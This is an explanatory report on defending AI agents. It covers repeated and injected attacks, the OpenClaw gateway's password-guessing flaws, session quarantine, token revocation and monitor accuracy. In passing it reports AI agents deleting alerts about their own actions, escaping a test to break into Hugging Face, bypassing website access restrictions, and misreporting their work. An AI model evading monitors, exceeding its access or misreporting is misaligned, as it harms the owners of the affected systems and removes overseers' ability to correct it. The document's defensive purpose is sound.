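An attacker can also benefit from sending the same request repeatedly without changing it. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a different answer each time. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B, a small and old model. Their strictest automatic grader found no successes with one answer per request, but at least one success for half of the requests with 100 answers each. An informal check by hand put that share at about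 42%.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compared resending a prompt with rewording it on another small model, which obeyed the most effective type of planted instruction about half the time. At least one of ten tries succeeded 93.6% of the time when the attacker resent the same prompt and 99.6% of the time when the prompt varied. The second figure is close to the 99.9% that the formula gives for independent tries, so tries with varied prompts were close to independent. Current leading models are much harder to break, so these rates don't carry over to them.

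The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in February 2026 that automated attacks using very large numbers of queries could defeat even the best-defended systems.

A rate limit restricts only attempts against the operator's own agent. An attacker can practise on another copy of the same model, or on a different model, and then send the operator a single email that already works. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker succeeded against all seven tested models on 28% of tasks, though it worked on each model separately. Anthropic's coding test used an attacker that had trained on earlier models. An attacker who practises elsewhere usually still has to guess which tools and instructions the operator's agent has.

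### OpenClaw: the exemption for local connections

Passwords are a simpler case, because an attacker who doesn't know Dana's password usually has to test guesses against the real login. A limit on guesses can therefore work very well, but only if it applies to everyone who can guess.

OpenClaw, the agent that the compromised Cline release installed, normally runs on its owner's computer. It can read the owner's messages and run commands on connected devices. A gateway program on the same computer controls who may instruct it by checking either a long random secret or a password. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from that computer, and its developers assumed that these connections were safe.

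The assumption was wrong because the owner's web browser is also on that computer and runs code from the sites the owner visits. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that a malicious web page could therefore connect to the gateway as if it were a local program. The gateway limited password guesses but exempted local connections. It neither counted nor logged their failed guesses, so the owner would have had no record of an attack. Once a local connection had the right password, the gateway approved it as a new trusted device without asking the owner.

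Oasis Security, which sells access controls for agents, demonstrated the whole attack in its laboratory and reached hundreds of guesses a second. An intruder who guessed correctly would have administrator rights and could instruct the agent, read its logs and list the connected devices. For a developer with the usual connections to chat and work tools, Oasis considers this equivalent to losing control of the whole computer.

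OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), the maintainers' advisory in a public database of open-source flaws, describes a serious problem that attackers could exploit only if the owner opened a malicious page and the gateway's password was feasible to guess. A long random secret would have prevented the attack. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025*, the US government's record of the flaw, rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and classes it as a failure to restrict excessive login attempts.

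The maintainers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report. The gateway now limits failed guesses from browsers even when the connection is local, checks which website a browser connection comes from, and no longer silently approves devices for such connections. Each of these changes alone would have made the attack harder. Requiring approval matters most when the attacker already knows the password, because a limit on failed guesses doesn't stop someone who enters the right password on the first try.

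### 10,000 passwords

Suppose the owner's password is one of 10,000 common ones and an attacker can make 300 guesses a second. Without a rate limit, the attacker can try the whole list in about 33 seconds.

At five guesses a minute, getting through the list takes 33 hours and 20 minutes, 3,600 times as long. The attacker will still find the password eventually if nothing interrupts the guessing. An interruption is likely in OpenClaw's case, because the malicious page has to stay open in the owner's browser throughout. A server that is always online lacks this protection, so the limit mainly gives its operator a day or so to notice the attack.

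A lockout after 100 failures limits the attacker to 100 of the 10,000 passwords, so the chance of success is 1% at any guessing speed. This holds only if the lockout lasts until the owner intervenes. If it ended automatically after an hour, the attacker could make another 100 guesses each time and finish the list in a little over four days.

The earlier formula doesn't quite fit passwords, because each wrong guess eliminates a candidate. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per guess, the formula gives 63% after 10,000 guesses, but an attacker who never repeats a guess is certain to succeed by then. Assuming that all passwords are equally likely also understates the risk, because real attackers start with the most popular ones. If 5% of owners use one of the top hundred passwords, the lockout leaves that 5% exposed. The operator should also reject popular passwords or, better, issue a random secret.

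A lockout also lets anyone who can reach the login shut Dana out by deliberately making 100 wrong guesses. To reduce this risk, the operator can let devices Dana has already approved keep working while it blocks new ones.

### Every way in needs the limit

OpenClaw's maintainers fixed several other gaps in the same protection between late February and early April 2026. The clearest example is OSV's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026), which describes a login path that accepted both device credentials and a shared password. An attacker who presented a fake device credential could guess the password without triggering OpenClaw's existing rate limit. The gap mattered only for weak passwords, and version 2026.3.31 closed it.

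VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.25* describes a missing rate limit on password checks for webhooks, the addresses where other services send automatic messages. Remote attackers could guess weak webhook passwords as fast as they liked.

The other two gaps were errors in counting. According to OSV's *GHSA-5847-rm3g-23mw*, the gateway treated two ways of writing the same network address as two clients, which doubled the allowance from 20 guesses a minute to 40. An attacker with the list of 10,000 passwords would have needed about four hours rather than eight. OSV's *GHSA-25wv-8phj-8p7r* concerns simultaneous logins. If a gateway looks up the count, checks the password and only then records a failure, many guesses can arrive while the count is still low. A safer design records each attempt before checking the password and removes the record if the login succeeds.

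To fix these flaws, the operator should put the counter in the code that checks the password, so that every login path has to use it. The counter should also keep a total for the password or account under attack, not just for each sender. An attacker who finds a new login path, or a second way to write an address, then adds to the same total.

### Which failures to count

A login system has to count failed logins, because a guessing attack consists mostly of failed attempts. If the gateway counted only successful logins, someone could make 9,999 wrong guesses and still have a count of zero.

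Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway does the opposite for tool calls and counts only the calls it allows against the rate limit. Each tool's counter is shared across a workspace, so if refused calls counted, an attacker could use up the whole workspace's allowance with them, as can happen in AgentCore.

The choice is also safer than it would be for passwords. As long as the rules and the user's permissions stay the same, aiAuthZ will refuse the same forbidden call every time, so p in the formula is zero and the number of tries makes no difference. A wrong password also fails every time, but an attacker can try a different password with each guess.

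An agent can vary its calls too. If it tries one web address after another, it may find one that the operator allowed by mistake. aiAuthZ gives the caller a reason for each refusal, which helps honest users and developers but also helps anyone searching for a gap. Kodathala's gateway logs every refusal, so the operator could count refusals separately and investigate when the count rises, without reducing anyone's allowance. This count is needed even more when a language model or a statistical filter makes the refusals, because a reworded request may get through.

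Failed prompt injections are harder to count. If the agent reads a planted email and ignores it, no system reports an error, and the operator may never know that anyone tried. The operator can instead measure exposure by counting how many messages from each outside sender the agents read in a day. One email can amount to many tries because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker can send it to a thousand inboxes. If the agent reads the email for all two thousand staff, and each reading has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. The true figure is probably lower, because identical emails tend to fail together, but a limit on each person's session would not reduce the risk.

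A single email can also give an attacker several attempts against the same person. If Dana asks the agent to check her mailbox every morning, it may read last week's planted message again each time. The software around the agent can prevent this by recording which outside emails the agent has already handled and leaving them out of later searches unless Dana asks for them.

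## Quarantine: how a session is isolated

A rate limit reduces the number of tries an attacker gets, but it does little once one has worked. If the helpdesk agent is obeying the false IT email, the operator has to stop the agent first and find out what happened afterwards. Quarantine lets the operator do both by stopping the session reversibly and keeping its state for review.

Other controls do part of what quarantine does. If the gateway refuses one request, the session continues and the agent can try something else. Throttling delays requests but eventually lets them through. A ban is meant to be permanent, so it needs firmer evidence than a suspicion. Revocation cancels a credential, but on its own it doesn't stop work already running or preserve evidence. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, confines every session from the start. It makes quarantine easier because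 the agent has fewer ways out, but it doesn't react to what the agent does.

### Responses from mild to severe

| Response | What the agent can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user for fresh proof of identity | Everything, once the user passes | Dana would pass while a planted email steers her agent |
| Slow the session down | Everything, at a lower rate | A single call can leak a password |
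| Switch to a less capable model | Everything its tools allow, with less skill | The agent's permissions stay the same |
| Allow reading only | Look things up and answer the user | An answer can carry data out, as in EchoLeak |
| Freeze the session | Nothing, until someone releases it | Legitimate work has to wait |
| End the session | Nothing, but the user can open a new one | Evidence may disappear |
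| Suspend the account | Nothing, in any of the user's sessions | All the user's other work stops too |

The first three responses leave the session connected to its tools, so they aren't quarantine. Read-only access is a partial quarantine, and freezing is a full one. Ending a session or suspending an account counts as quarantine only if the operator saves the state first and can restore access later.

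The operator can go straight to a severe response. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a security system for agents on supercomputers that bases its response on the seriousness of the violation. It limits the agent's processor time and memory for a minor violation, cuts the agent off from shared storage for a moderate one, suspends the agent's job for a severe one, and ends the job and revokes the credentials for a critical one. In a small test with four kinds of attack, AEGIS checked the agent every second and detected each attack in all three trials, typically after about half a second.

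A suspension can also affect users who did not cause it. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models when a customer's traffic looks suspicious. If the customer labels each end user's requests with a separate identifier, OpenAI can block just that user, after warnings and human review. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access.

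### Switching to a less capable model

Harmful cybersecurity requests are often hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from a programmer fixing it or from an attacker. A less capable model is a compromise, because it still gives the programmer an answer but gives the attacker less help. When activity looks unsafe, OpenAI may therefore "route prompts to safer or less capable models", block the output or consider action against the account.

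For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cybersecurity and a second model to judge how dangerous they were. It used the results to send some high-risk requests to a weaker model. It also tracked each account's risk over time, which could lead to a warning, restricted access, suspension or a ban. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) identifies the weaker model as GPT-5.2. Users could see the switch from a notice in the product and the model name in the response logs. After repeated flags, every request from the account could go to the weaker model until the user qualified for OpenAI's access programme or the restriction ended.

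According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a flagged GPT-5.6 request went through an additional check, which could take some time, and the user might get the option to retry it on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI said it would not silently switch models through this control. A later version of the page still describes the check but no longer mentions the weaker model.

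OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a different middle step for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. OpenAI trained the model to have a more cautious setting, which the company can turn on for users who seem to pose a high risk. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that in this setting the model refuses most security work that has both defensive and offensive uses. The user keeps the stronger model for everything else.

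Anthropic also switches models. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers objected in June 2026 when Anthropic's Fable 5 model switched to a weaker one without telling the user, for some work on building AI, and that Anthropic agreed to make the switch visible. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 and 5.5 users see a notice and a label showing which model answered, and that they can choose to have the conversation pause instead. The checks that trigger a switch cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a stranger's document could cause one.

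A weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the model's skill. The helpdesk agent is dangerous because of its permissions, and a weaker model could still reset accounts. It would probably also be easier to steer, as low-cost models were in Mellafe Zuvic's test. Read-only access is a better middle step for the helpdesk agent, as long as the gateway also blocks messages to outsiders.

### Freezing the helpdesk agent

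Suppose that at 10:05 Dana's agent tries to send her new payroll password to an outside address, and the gateway blocks it. By then the agent has read the false IT email and reset her account. It has also started a sub-agent, a second agent working for the first, to search old tickets, and scheduled a follow-up for 8:00 the next morning.

The gateway first refuses every new message and tool call that belongs to Dana's session. This requires an identifier that covers the whole session. OpenAI's monitoring for Astra can automatically pause or end a conversation, but some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. For those, OpenAI can alert the customer but can't pause the conversation automatically.

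Next, the operator resolves the tool calls already under way. A call may have finished or failed, or it may have reached the payroll system without returning a reply. The operator should check the payroll system rather than rely on the agent's report, because agents sometimes misreport their own work. Resending a call whose outcome is unknown could reset the account twice unless the system recognises repeated calls. If the account has a new password that nobody has received, someone in IT has to finish the reset by hand so that Dana can log in.

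The login service then revokes the session's access and refresh tokens, including any that the agent passed to the sub-agent. Separate identities let it do this without disturbing other agents. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers gave each agent in a group its own signed identity and planted a false credential as bait. The gateway revoked three attacking agents' access when each first used the false credential, between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving it. It refused their 58 later requests while other agents kept their access. In another run, it also revoked the access of a legitimate agent that had the correct credential but chose to use the false one.

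Revoking these tokens may not stop the follow-up at 8:00. A scheduler often runs jobs with its own credential, so the job could open a new session and continue the attack. The operator also has to cancel everything the session queued. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) calls the goal quiescence, a state in which no work that depends on the original permission is still running. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) recommends a tested procedure that halts an agent and covers its credentials and queued actions.

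The operator also seals the agent's memory, so that investigators can read it but no agent can. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), an agent acted on a policy that was no longer valid and wrote its decision in a journal. A second agent, which never saw the old policy, read the journal while answering an ordinary question and repeated the dangerous action in 42 of 62 runs. Filtering what the second agent read reduced this to 13 of 62 but did not eliminate it. The operator should therefore seal everything the frozen session wrote, as well as the email that caused the problem.

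Messages to other agents need the same treatment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation that Goli cites found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. Freezing one of these agents would not have stopped the others from reading what it had already posted.

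The evidence should include the text the model read, its tool calls and their results, and the gateway's decisions. The operator has to copy the agent's working state before ending its process, and keep the copy where the agent can't reach it. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts about its own actions.

Someone then has to tell Dana, as well as the team that owns the agent and anyone else whose systems it touched. Dana should be told by phone or another channel that the agent doesn't control. Such notices can come very late. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government website on 18 June 2026 and opened non-public files. The government agency Services Australia received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

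Finally, the operator sets terms for release, including who decides and what they must check. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a security system for companies that lets some users regain access by passing a challenge. In other cases, only the security team can restore access, and it may interview the user and their manager first. Some of OpenAI's restrictions on its cyber models last at most seven days, and users can appeal to regain access sooner. In some products that use Astra, the user can review what the agent did and resume the conversation, with monitoring still on.

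Dana shouldn't be the only one to approve her agent's release, because she may still believe the email came from IT. A reviewer should confirm that her payroll account is safe and that no queued work remains. Giving her a new session is also safer than resuming the old one, because the planted text is still in the old session's context and the agent could read it again and make the same call.

### Why a website needs fewer steps

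An operator ends an ordinary web session by deleting its identifier from the server. The visitor then has to log in again at the next click. The website usually does nothing between clicks, so the operator has no unfinished plan to stop, and the website has no sub-agents or notes that might influence a later visit.

The helpdesk agent can continue working after Dana closes the chat. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) notes that long tasks can outlive their first access tokens, so the software has to renew them, perhaps with no user present. Agents routinely do this kind of work, and some websites have similar problems on a smaller scale. A scheduled bank transfer will still go out after the customer logs off, and an app connected to an email account may keep its access.

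### Why revocation takes time

Many access tokens contain an expiry time and a signature that the receiving system can check for itself. A payroll system, for example, can accept a token without contacting the login service, which saves time and lets people work even if the login service is down. But this also means it will accept a token that the login service has revoked, until the token expires.

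One remedy is for the payroll system to check every token with the login service. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the extra delay acceptable in most cases. The delay should matter even less for an agent that already waits seconds for its model to choose each call. The login service can instead issue tokens that last about five minutes and refuse to renew them after a revocation. Another design links each token to the one it came from, so a service can check the whole chain back to Dana's login. Revoking one token then also cancels every token derived from it, but the check takes longer as the chain grows.

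Tokens in other organisations' systems are harder to revoke. If the helpdesk agent passes part of Dana's request to the payroll provider's agent, the provider may issue its own tokens, which her company can't cancel. Some kinds of token also let an agent pass on a more limited version without contacting the issuer. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) reports that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls revocation across such chains "largely unsolved". Wei and Xiong also point out that revoking read access doesn't recall information already sent out.

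Operators can reduce the number of tokens they might have to track down. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may stay valid after its task is complete. Their remedies include limiting how often an agent can use a token and revoking the token when a particular event occurs. For example, the login service could revoke the helpdesk agent's delegated access token as soon as Dana's ticket closes.

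### Standards for announcing a revocation

OAuth has had a standard for revoking tokens since 2013. A program sends a token to the login service that issued it, which then invalidates it. Revocation doesn't notify the systems that accept the token, but a related standard, token introspection, lets them check whether it is still active. OAuth's token exchange standard, which can create delegated access tokens, leaves it to each implementation whether revoking the original token also revokes the new ones.

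The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, finalised in September 2025, lets a service that detects a change send a signed message to the services that have subscribed. The accompanying Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines several of these messages, including one for reporting that a session is no longer valid. Dana's company could use it to warn the payroll provider within seconds if both supported it, but the provider would still decide whether to act. The 2025 messages cover changes to sessions, credentials and devices, but not cases where one agent withdraws authority from another.

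### VERA: which agents should lose access

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) determines which agents should lose access when someone withdraws a single delegation. Suppose the helpdesk agent and an onboarding agent have each authorized a directory agent to look up staff records, and the directory agent has in turn authorized a search agent at another company. If the operator withdraws only the helpdesk agent's delegation, the directory and search agents should keep working, because the onboarding agent's authorization still covers them.

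A simple system would revoke the directory agent and everything below it, interrupting the onboarding work. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. If the helpdesk agent had been the only source of authority, both agents should lose access, but a system that covers only one company would miss the search agent, a case of under-revocation.

To define the right result, they draw the delegations as a graph G, in which each arrow e stands for one agent authorizing another. The set reach(G) contains every agent connected by an unbroken chain of arrows to a trusted starting point, such as Dana's login. Withdrawing e should revoke the agents in

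reach(G) but not in reach(G without e)

These are the agents that had a valid chain before the withdrawal and have none afterwards.

Software has to consider simultaneous withdrawals together. Withdrawing only the helpdesk agent's delegation or only the onboarding agent's revokes no agent, but withdrawing both leaves the directory agent without authority. Software that worked out the result of each withdrawal separately and then combined the results would leave the directory agent running. In random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets of withdrawals that Liu and colleagues tried.

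The researchers also tested VERA on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, and ran each combination 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had authority from more than one source. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another source of authority, VERA kept it running, while revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it. Revocation within one company missed at least one party in all 880 cases that should have crossed a company boundary. VERA's perfect score follows from its definition of the right answer, so the useful finding is how often the simpler methods fail, though the researchers created the workflows themselves.

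The calculation took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signed proof took almost half a second, but a system does this only when a revocation arrives, not on every tool call. The signatures let another company check the result without asking a central service.

VERA assumes that one valid source of authority is enough, so a company that requires two approvals would need a different rule. It also relies on other systems to deliver revocations. To quarantine agents, the operator must know which agents read the planted text as well as which lost authority. If the directory agent read it, the operator should freeze that agent even though the onboarding agent still authorizes it. Liu and colleagues accept that broader revocation suits other purposes, such as responding to a stolen key.

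### The cost of a half-hour delay

Suppose an agent makes 10 tool calls a minute and a reviewer needs half an hour to decide whether its session is malicious. If the agent keeps working, it makes 300 calls before the review ends, or 1,500 with four sub-agents working at the same rate. If the gateway freezes the session within six seconds, only about one more call per agent gets through, and the main drawback of the review is that Dana has to wait.

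Freezing the session at the gateway doesn't block systems that the agent can reach directly with its access token. For those, Liu and colleagues suggest allowing for up to

v × (TTL + δ)

further calls, where v is the number of calls a minute, TTL is the lifetime of the token, and δ is the time the revocation takes to arrive. In the worst case, the agent renews its token just before the revocation arrives and uses the new one until it expires. At 10 calls a minute, with one-hour tokens and a one-minute delay, this allows 610 calls. Five-minute tokens reduce the number to 60. Delivering the revocation instantly, but keeping the one-hour tokens, would save only 10 calls.

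Detection time adds to the total. Goli praises AISI for containing an agent within an hour after it misbehaved in a security test, which was quick by the standards of 2026. An agent making 10 calls a minute could make 600 in an hour, unless it ran out of budget first.

OpenAI's monitoring for Astra runs alongside the agent, so harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. This is acceptable for searches and ticket notes, which rarely do lasting damage within the company. For irreversible actions, the gateway should wait for the monitor's result before allowing the call. If the check took as long as AEGIS's, a password reset would take about half a second longer.

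## Deciding when to quarantine

Freezing Dana's session was an easy decision because the gateway had just blocked an attempt to send her new password to an outside address. Operators usually have weaker evidence, such as a burst of refused requests or a tool the user has never needed before. Waiting for proof lets a real attacker keep working, but acting on every hint mostly interrupts honest users.

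### Signals in an agent's traffic

According to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), James P. Anderson suggested in 1980 that operators could spot a stolen account by unusual hours of use, frequency of use, data volume and access patterns. These signals depend on the account's owner having regular habits. Dana works office hours, reads at human speed and opens the same few screens. Her agent may run a follow-up at 3 a.m., make several calls a second, search thousands of tickets to answer one question, and choose different tools for the same request from one day to the next. An agent's ordinary work can therefore trigger all four signals.

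Other common signals have innocent explanations too. A hundred failed logins in an hour would be strange for a person, but a scheduled job that retries an expired credential every ten seconds will fail 360 times in that hour. Refused requests are weaker evidence than they look, because the agents that Jha and colleagues tested often tried to get around obstacles during ordinary tasks. Nearly identical messages from a hundred staff within ten minutes could result from a coordinated attack or a payroll outage.

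*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that faults in conventional software usually show clear symptoms, while attacks on language models cause failures that depend on context. It recommends logging signals specific to language model applications, including sudden bursts of tool calls, repeated attempts to get past a refusal, and tool results that read like instructions when they should contain only data. It is a position paper and does not measure how well these signals work.

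Operators of agents can record what the user asked for and every action that followed, then compare the two. If the user only asked for help with a login, sending a password to an outside address is suspicious regardless of when or how fast the agent does it.

### Most flagged sessions are harmless

Suppose a company's agents handle 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. A detector flags 95% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). It flags 95 malicious sessions and 999 harmless ones, so only 8.7% of the 1,094 flagged sessions are malicious.

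In general, if b is the share of all sessions that are malicious, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate, then

share of flagged sessions that are malicious = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

| False positive rate | Harmless sessions flagged | Malicious sessions flagged | Share of flagged sessions that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 95 | 0.9% |
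| 1% | 999 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

Catching more malicious sessions barely raises the share of flagged sessions that are malicious. At a 1% false positive rate, catching all 100 would raise it only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

Axelsson described this problem for computer networks, using the example of a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion must wrongly flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expects that people will have stopped responding to alarms by that point.

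A monitor that checks every tool call an agent makes is more likely to flag a harmless session, because each call is another chance to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one harmless call in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a session of 40 harmless calls has a 3.9% chance of at least one false flag. To keep that chance at 0.1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless call in 40,000.

The same detector's flags are more often correct where attacks are more common. If 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions were malicious, 49% of the sessions flagged at a 1% false positive rate would be malicious. Acting more readily on a flag therefore makes sense in riskier sessions, such as those started from a public form or those in which the agent has read an outside email.

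### What to automate and what to leave to people

If the gateway automatically froze every session that the 1% detector flagged, it would interrupt about 10.5 harmless sessions for each malicious one. That is worthwhile if stopping one attack does more good than 10.5 interruptions do harm. A five-minute pause before an account reset probably meets this condition, but a permanent ban doesn't, since the operator would ban about ten innocent people for every attacker.

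Reviewing all 1,094 flagged sessions by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 182 hours, or about 23 working days. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the operator would have 195 sessions to review, which would take about four working days. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also stop looking carefully. Axelsson mentions that security specialists had long known that burglar alarms are weakest in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

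A second check can narrow the list before anyone reads it. If it also catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 90 malicious and 10 harmless sessions remain. But two detectors that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes, so the operator should choose a second check that uses different evidence. If the first detector is a language model, for example, a rule about where passwords may be sent is a better second check than another language model.

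An automatic freeze is reasonable when it is short and covers only the suspicious session or tool. Longer restrictions need more evidence and usually human review. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user and bans the account if the requests continue. The developer has a person review the most serious cases before reporting anyone to the authorities.

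### The race between success and detection

Detection can end an attack before the attacker reaches a cap on attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the operator catches each failed attempt with probability d and immediately stops the attacker. Let W be the probability that the attacker succeeds before being caught.

A try can end in three ways. It succeeds with chance p. It fails and the operator notices with chance (1 − p)d. Otherwise, with chance (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails unnoticed and the attacker is back at the start, with the same chance W as before. So

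W = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)W

and solving for W gives

W = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 1% and d is 5%, the attacker wins 17% of the time. If d is 50%, this falls to 2%. Without detection, W is 100%, because an attacker with unlimited tries eventually succeeds. When p is small compared with d, W is roughly p/d, so doubling the chance of detection helps about as much as making the agent twice as hard to attack.

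The formula assumes that p and d are the same for every try, that the operator can notice only failed tries, that detection stops the attacker immediately and permanently, and that the attacker never gives up. If the attacker learns from failures, p rises. For prompt injection, d may be close to zero, because failed tries usually go unnoticed.

Detection is much less effective when the operator responds slowly. Suppose the operator notices half of all failed tries. If the attacker can make 50 more tries before the operator responds, the attacker's chance of success rises from 2% to 41%. If a rate limit allows only five tries in that time, the chance rises to 6.8%. An operator whose reviewers are slow therefore needs a tighter limit, or an automatic freeze that lasts until the reviewers decide.

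If the gateway also stops a share s of successful tries before they do harm, the attacker's chance falls to (1 − s)W. With d at 5%, blocking 95% of the harmful actions an injected agent attempts would reduce the attacker's chance from 17% to less than 1%.

If the attacker can return after a ban, perhaps with a new account, detection only delays them, and the length of the delay depends on how hard it is to return. At p = 1% and d = 50%, the attacker would go through about 50 bans on average before succeeding, compared with five at d = 5%. To test safeguards, Clymer and colleagues propose leaving the testers' accounts open, telling them when the system would have banned them, and adding the time needed to get around a ban to their score. A separate team measures that time. The developer can then estimate whether the total effort would deter a person with limited time and money.

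### Watching a user over time

Some misuse is hard to recognise in any single request. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector does better when it can see a user's history. They used biology requests and labelled a request harmful if it derived from a question that well-protected models refuse.

The first detector evaluated one request at a time. The alternative stored up to 30 of each user's requests, choosing those that looked most suspicious, however old they were. A language model then evaluated the stored requests together. Simulated users had sent between 10 and 400 requests.

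Brown and colleagues report the results as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where random guessing gives 0.5. With the per-user record, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small model trained for this task and from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger general model. A simpler record of the most recent requests worked when many of a user's requests were harmful but failed when few were, because harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of the record. Keeping the most suspicious requests reduced this problem, but there were still many false positives when the proportion of harmful requests was low.

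At a 1% false positive rate, quarantine based on a detector with an AUC of 0.86 could still miss most harmful users. Brown and colleagues don't give catch rates at a fixed false positive rate, but we can estimate them roughly. If harmful and harmless scores both followed bell curves of the same width, the rise in AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 would bring a large gain, from about 6% of harmful users caught to 21%. The models tested are now old, so current ones may do better.

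The method depends on linking all of a person's requests to one account, which a helpdesk with company logins can do more reliably than a public service. The operator must also keep a list of each employee's most suspicious messages, and should limit who can read it and delete old entries.

### Judging the agent's actions

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) compares monitors on about 6,200 simulated agent conversations. In some, the user is pursuing a harmful goal, while in others the user is honest but a tool result contains a prompt injection. The monitors are language models that score each step for suspicion, and they differ in their input and in what they evaluate.

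The table gives the best results, at a false positive rate of at most 10%, for four monitors that run on Gemma 4, an openly available Google model. "In time" means that the monitor raised its first flag after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the action that carried out the attacker's goal.

| What the monitor saw | What it judged | Harmful users caught | Caught in time | Injections caught | Caught in time |
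|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent behind the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | No workable threshold | No workable threshold |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotes that a model picked from the conversation | How suspicious the agent's behaviour was | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

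Giving the whole conversation to monitors that judged the agent's action raised their catch rate from 78.4% to 94.3% for harmful users and from 81.5% to 99.7% for injections. But the compute the monitor uses then grows with the square of the conversation's length, as the agent's does.

Judging intent worked well against harmful users but failed on injections. Every injection conversation in the benchmark contains a planted instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor looking for harmful content reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent obeys it. Gemma 4 could not flag any attacks without also flagging at least 63% of the harmless conversations. For Qwen3.6 27B, the minimum was 13%, still above the limit. When Pramod and colleagues told the monitor to judge only what the agent did, it could distinguish an agent that obeyed the instruction from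 one that only read it.

The figures for catching harmful users in time are low mostly because of early flags. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparatory steps, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis. An operator who mainly wants to prevent harm may not mind an early flag, but a reviewer who opens the session will find little evidence, and an honest user could have taken many of the same steps. The timing results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same conversations they tested it on. Setting thresholds beforehand lowered the in-time figures for harmful users by about 12 percentage points on average.

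Even the best of these monitors isn't accurate enough to trigger quarantine on its own. At the 10% false positive rate, if one session in 1,000 were malicious, about 99% of the sessions it flagged would be harmless. In five of the six results for Gemma 4's three main monitors, raising the threshold couldn't bring the rate down to 2%, because too many harmless conversations had already received the highest possible score. Real traffic could also be harder to classify, because Pramod and colleagues used one model to write all the conversations and didn't design the main test around attackers who try to fool the monitor.

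Refusals caused many of the false alarms. Pramod and colleagues created versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions on most models. The monitor that judged intent usually flagged 82% to 99%, often treating the refusal as confirmation of harm. Freezing such a session achieves little, because the agent has already declined. The operator could instead let the session continue and note the request on the account, since it is still evidence about the user.

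### Anthropic's 2025 espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the provider had to act on accounts instead of single requests. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' systems. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets, which included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

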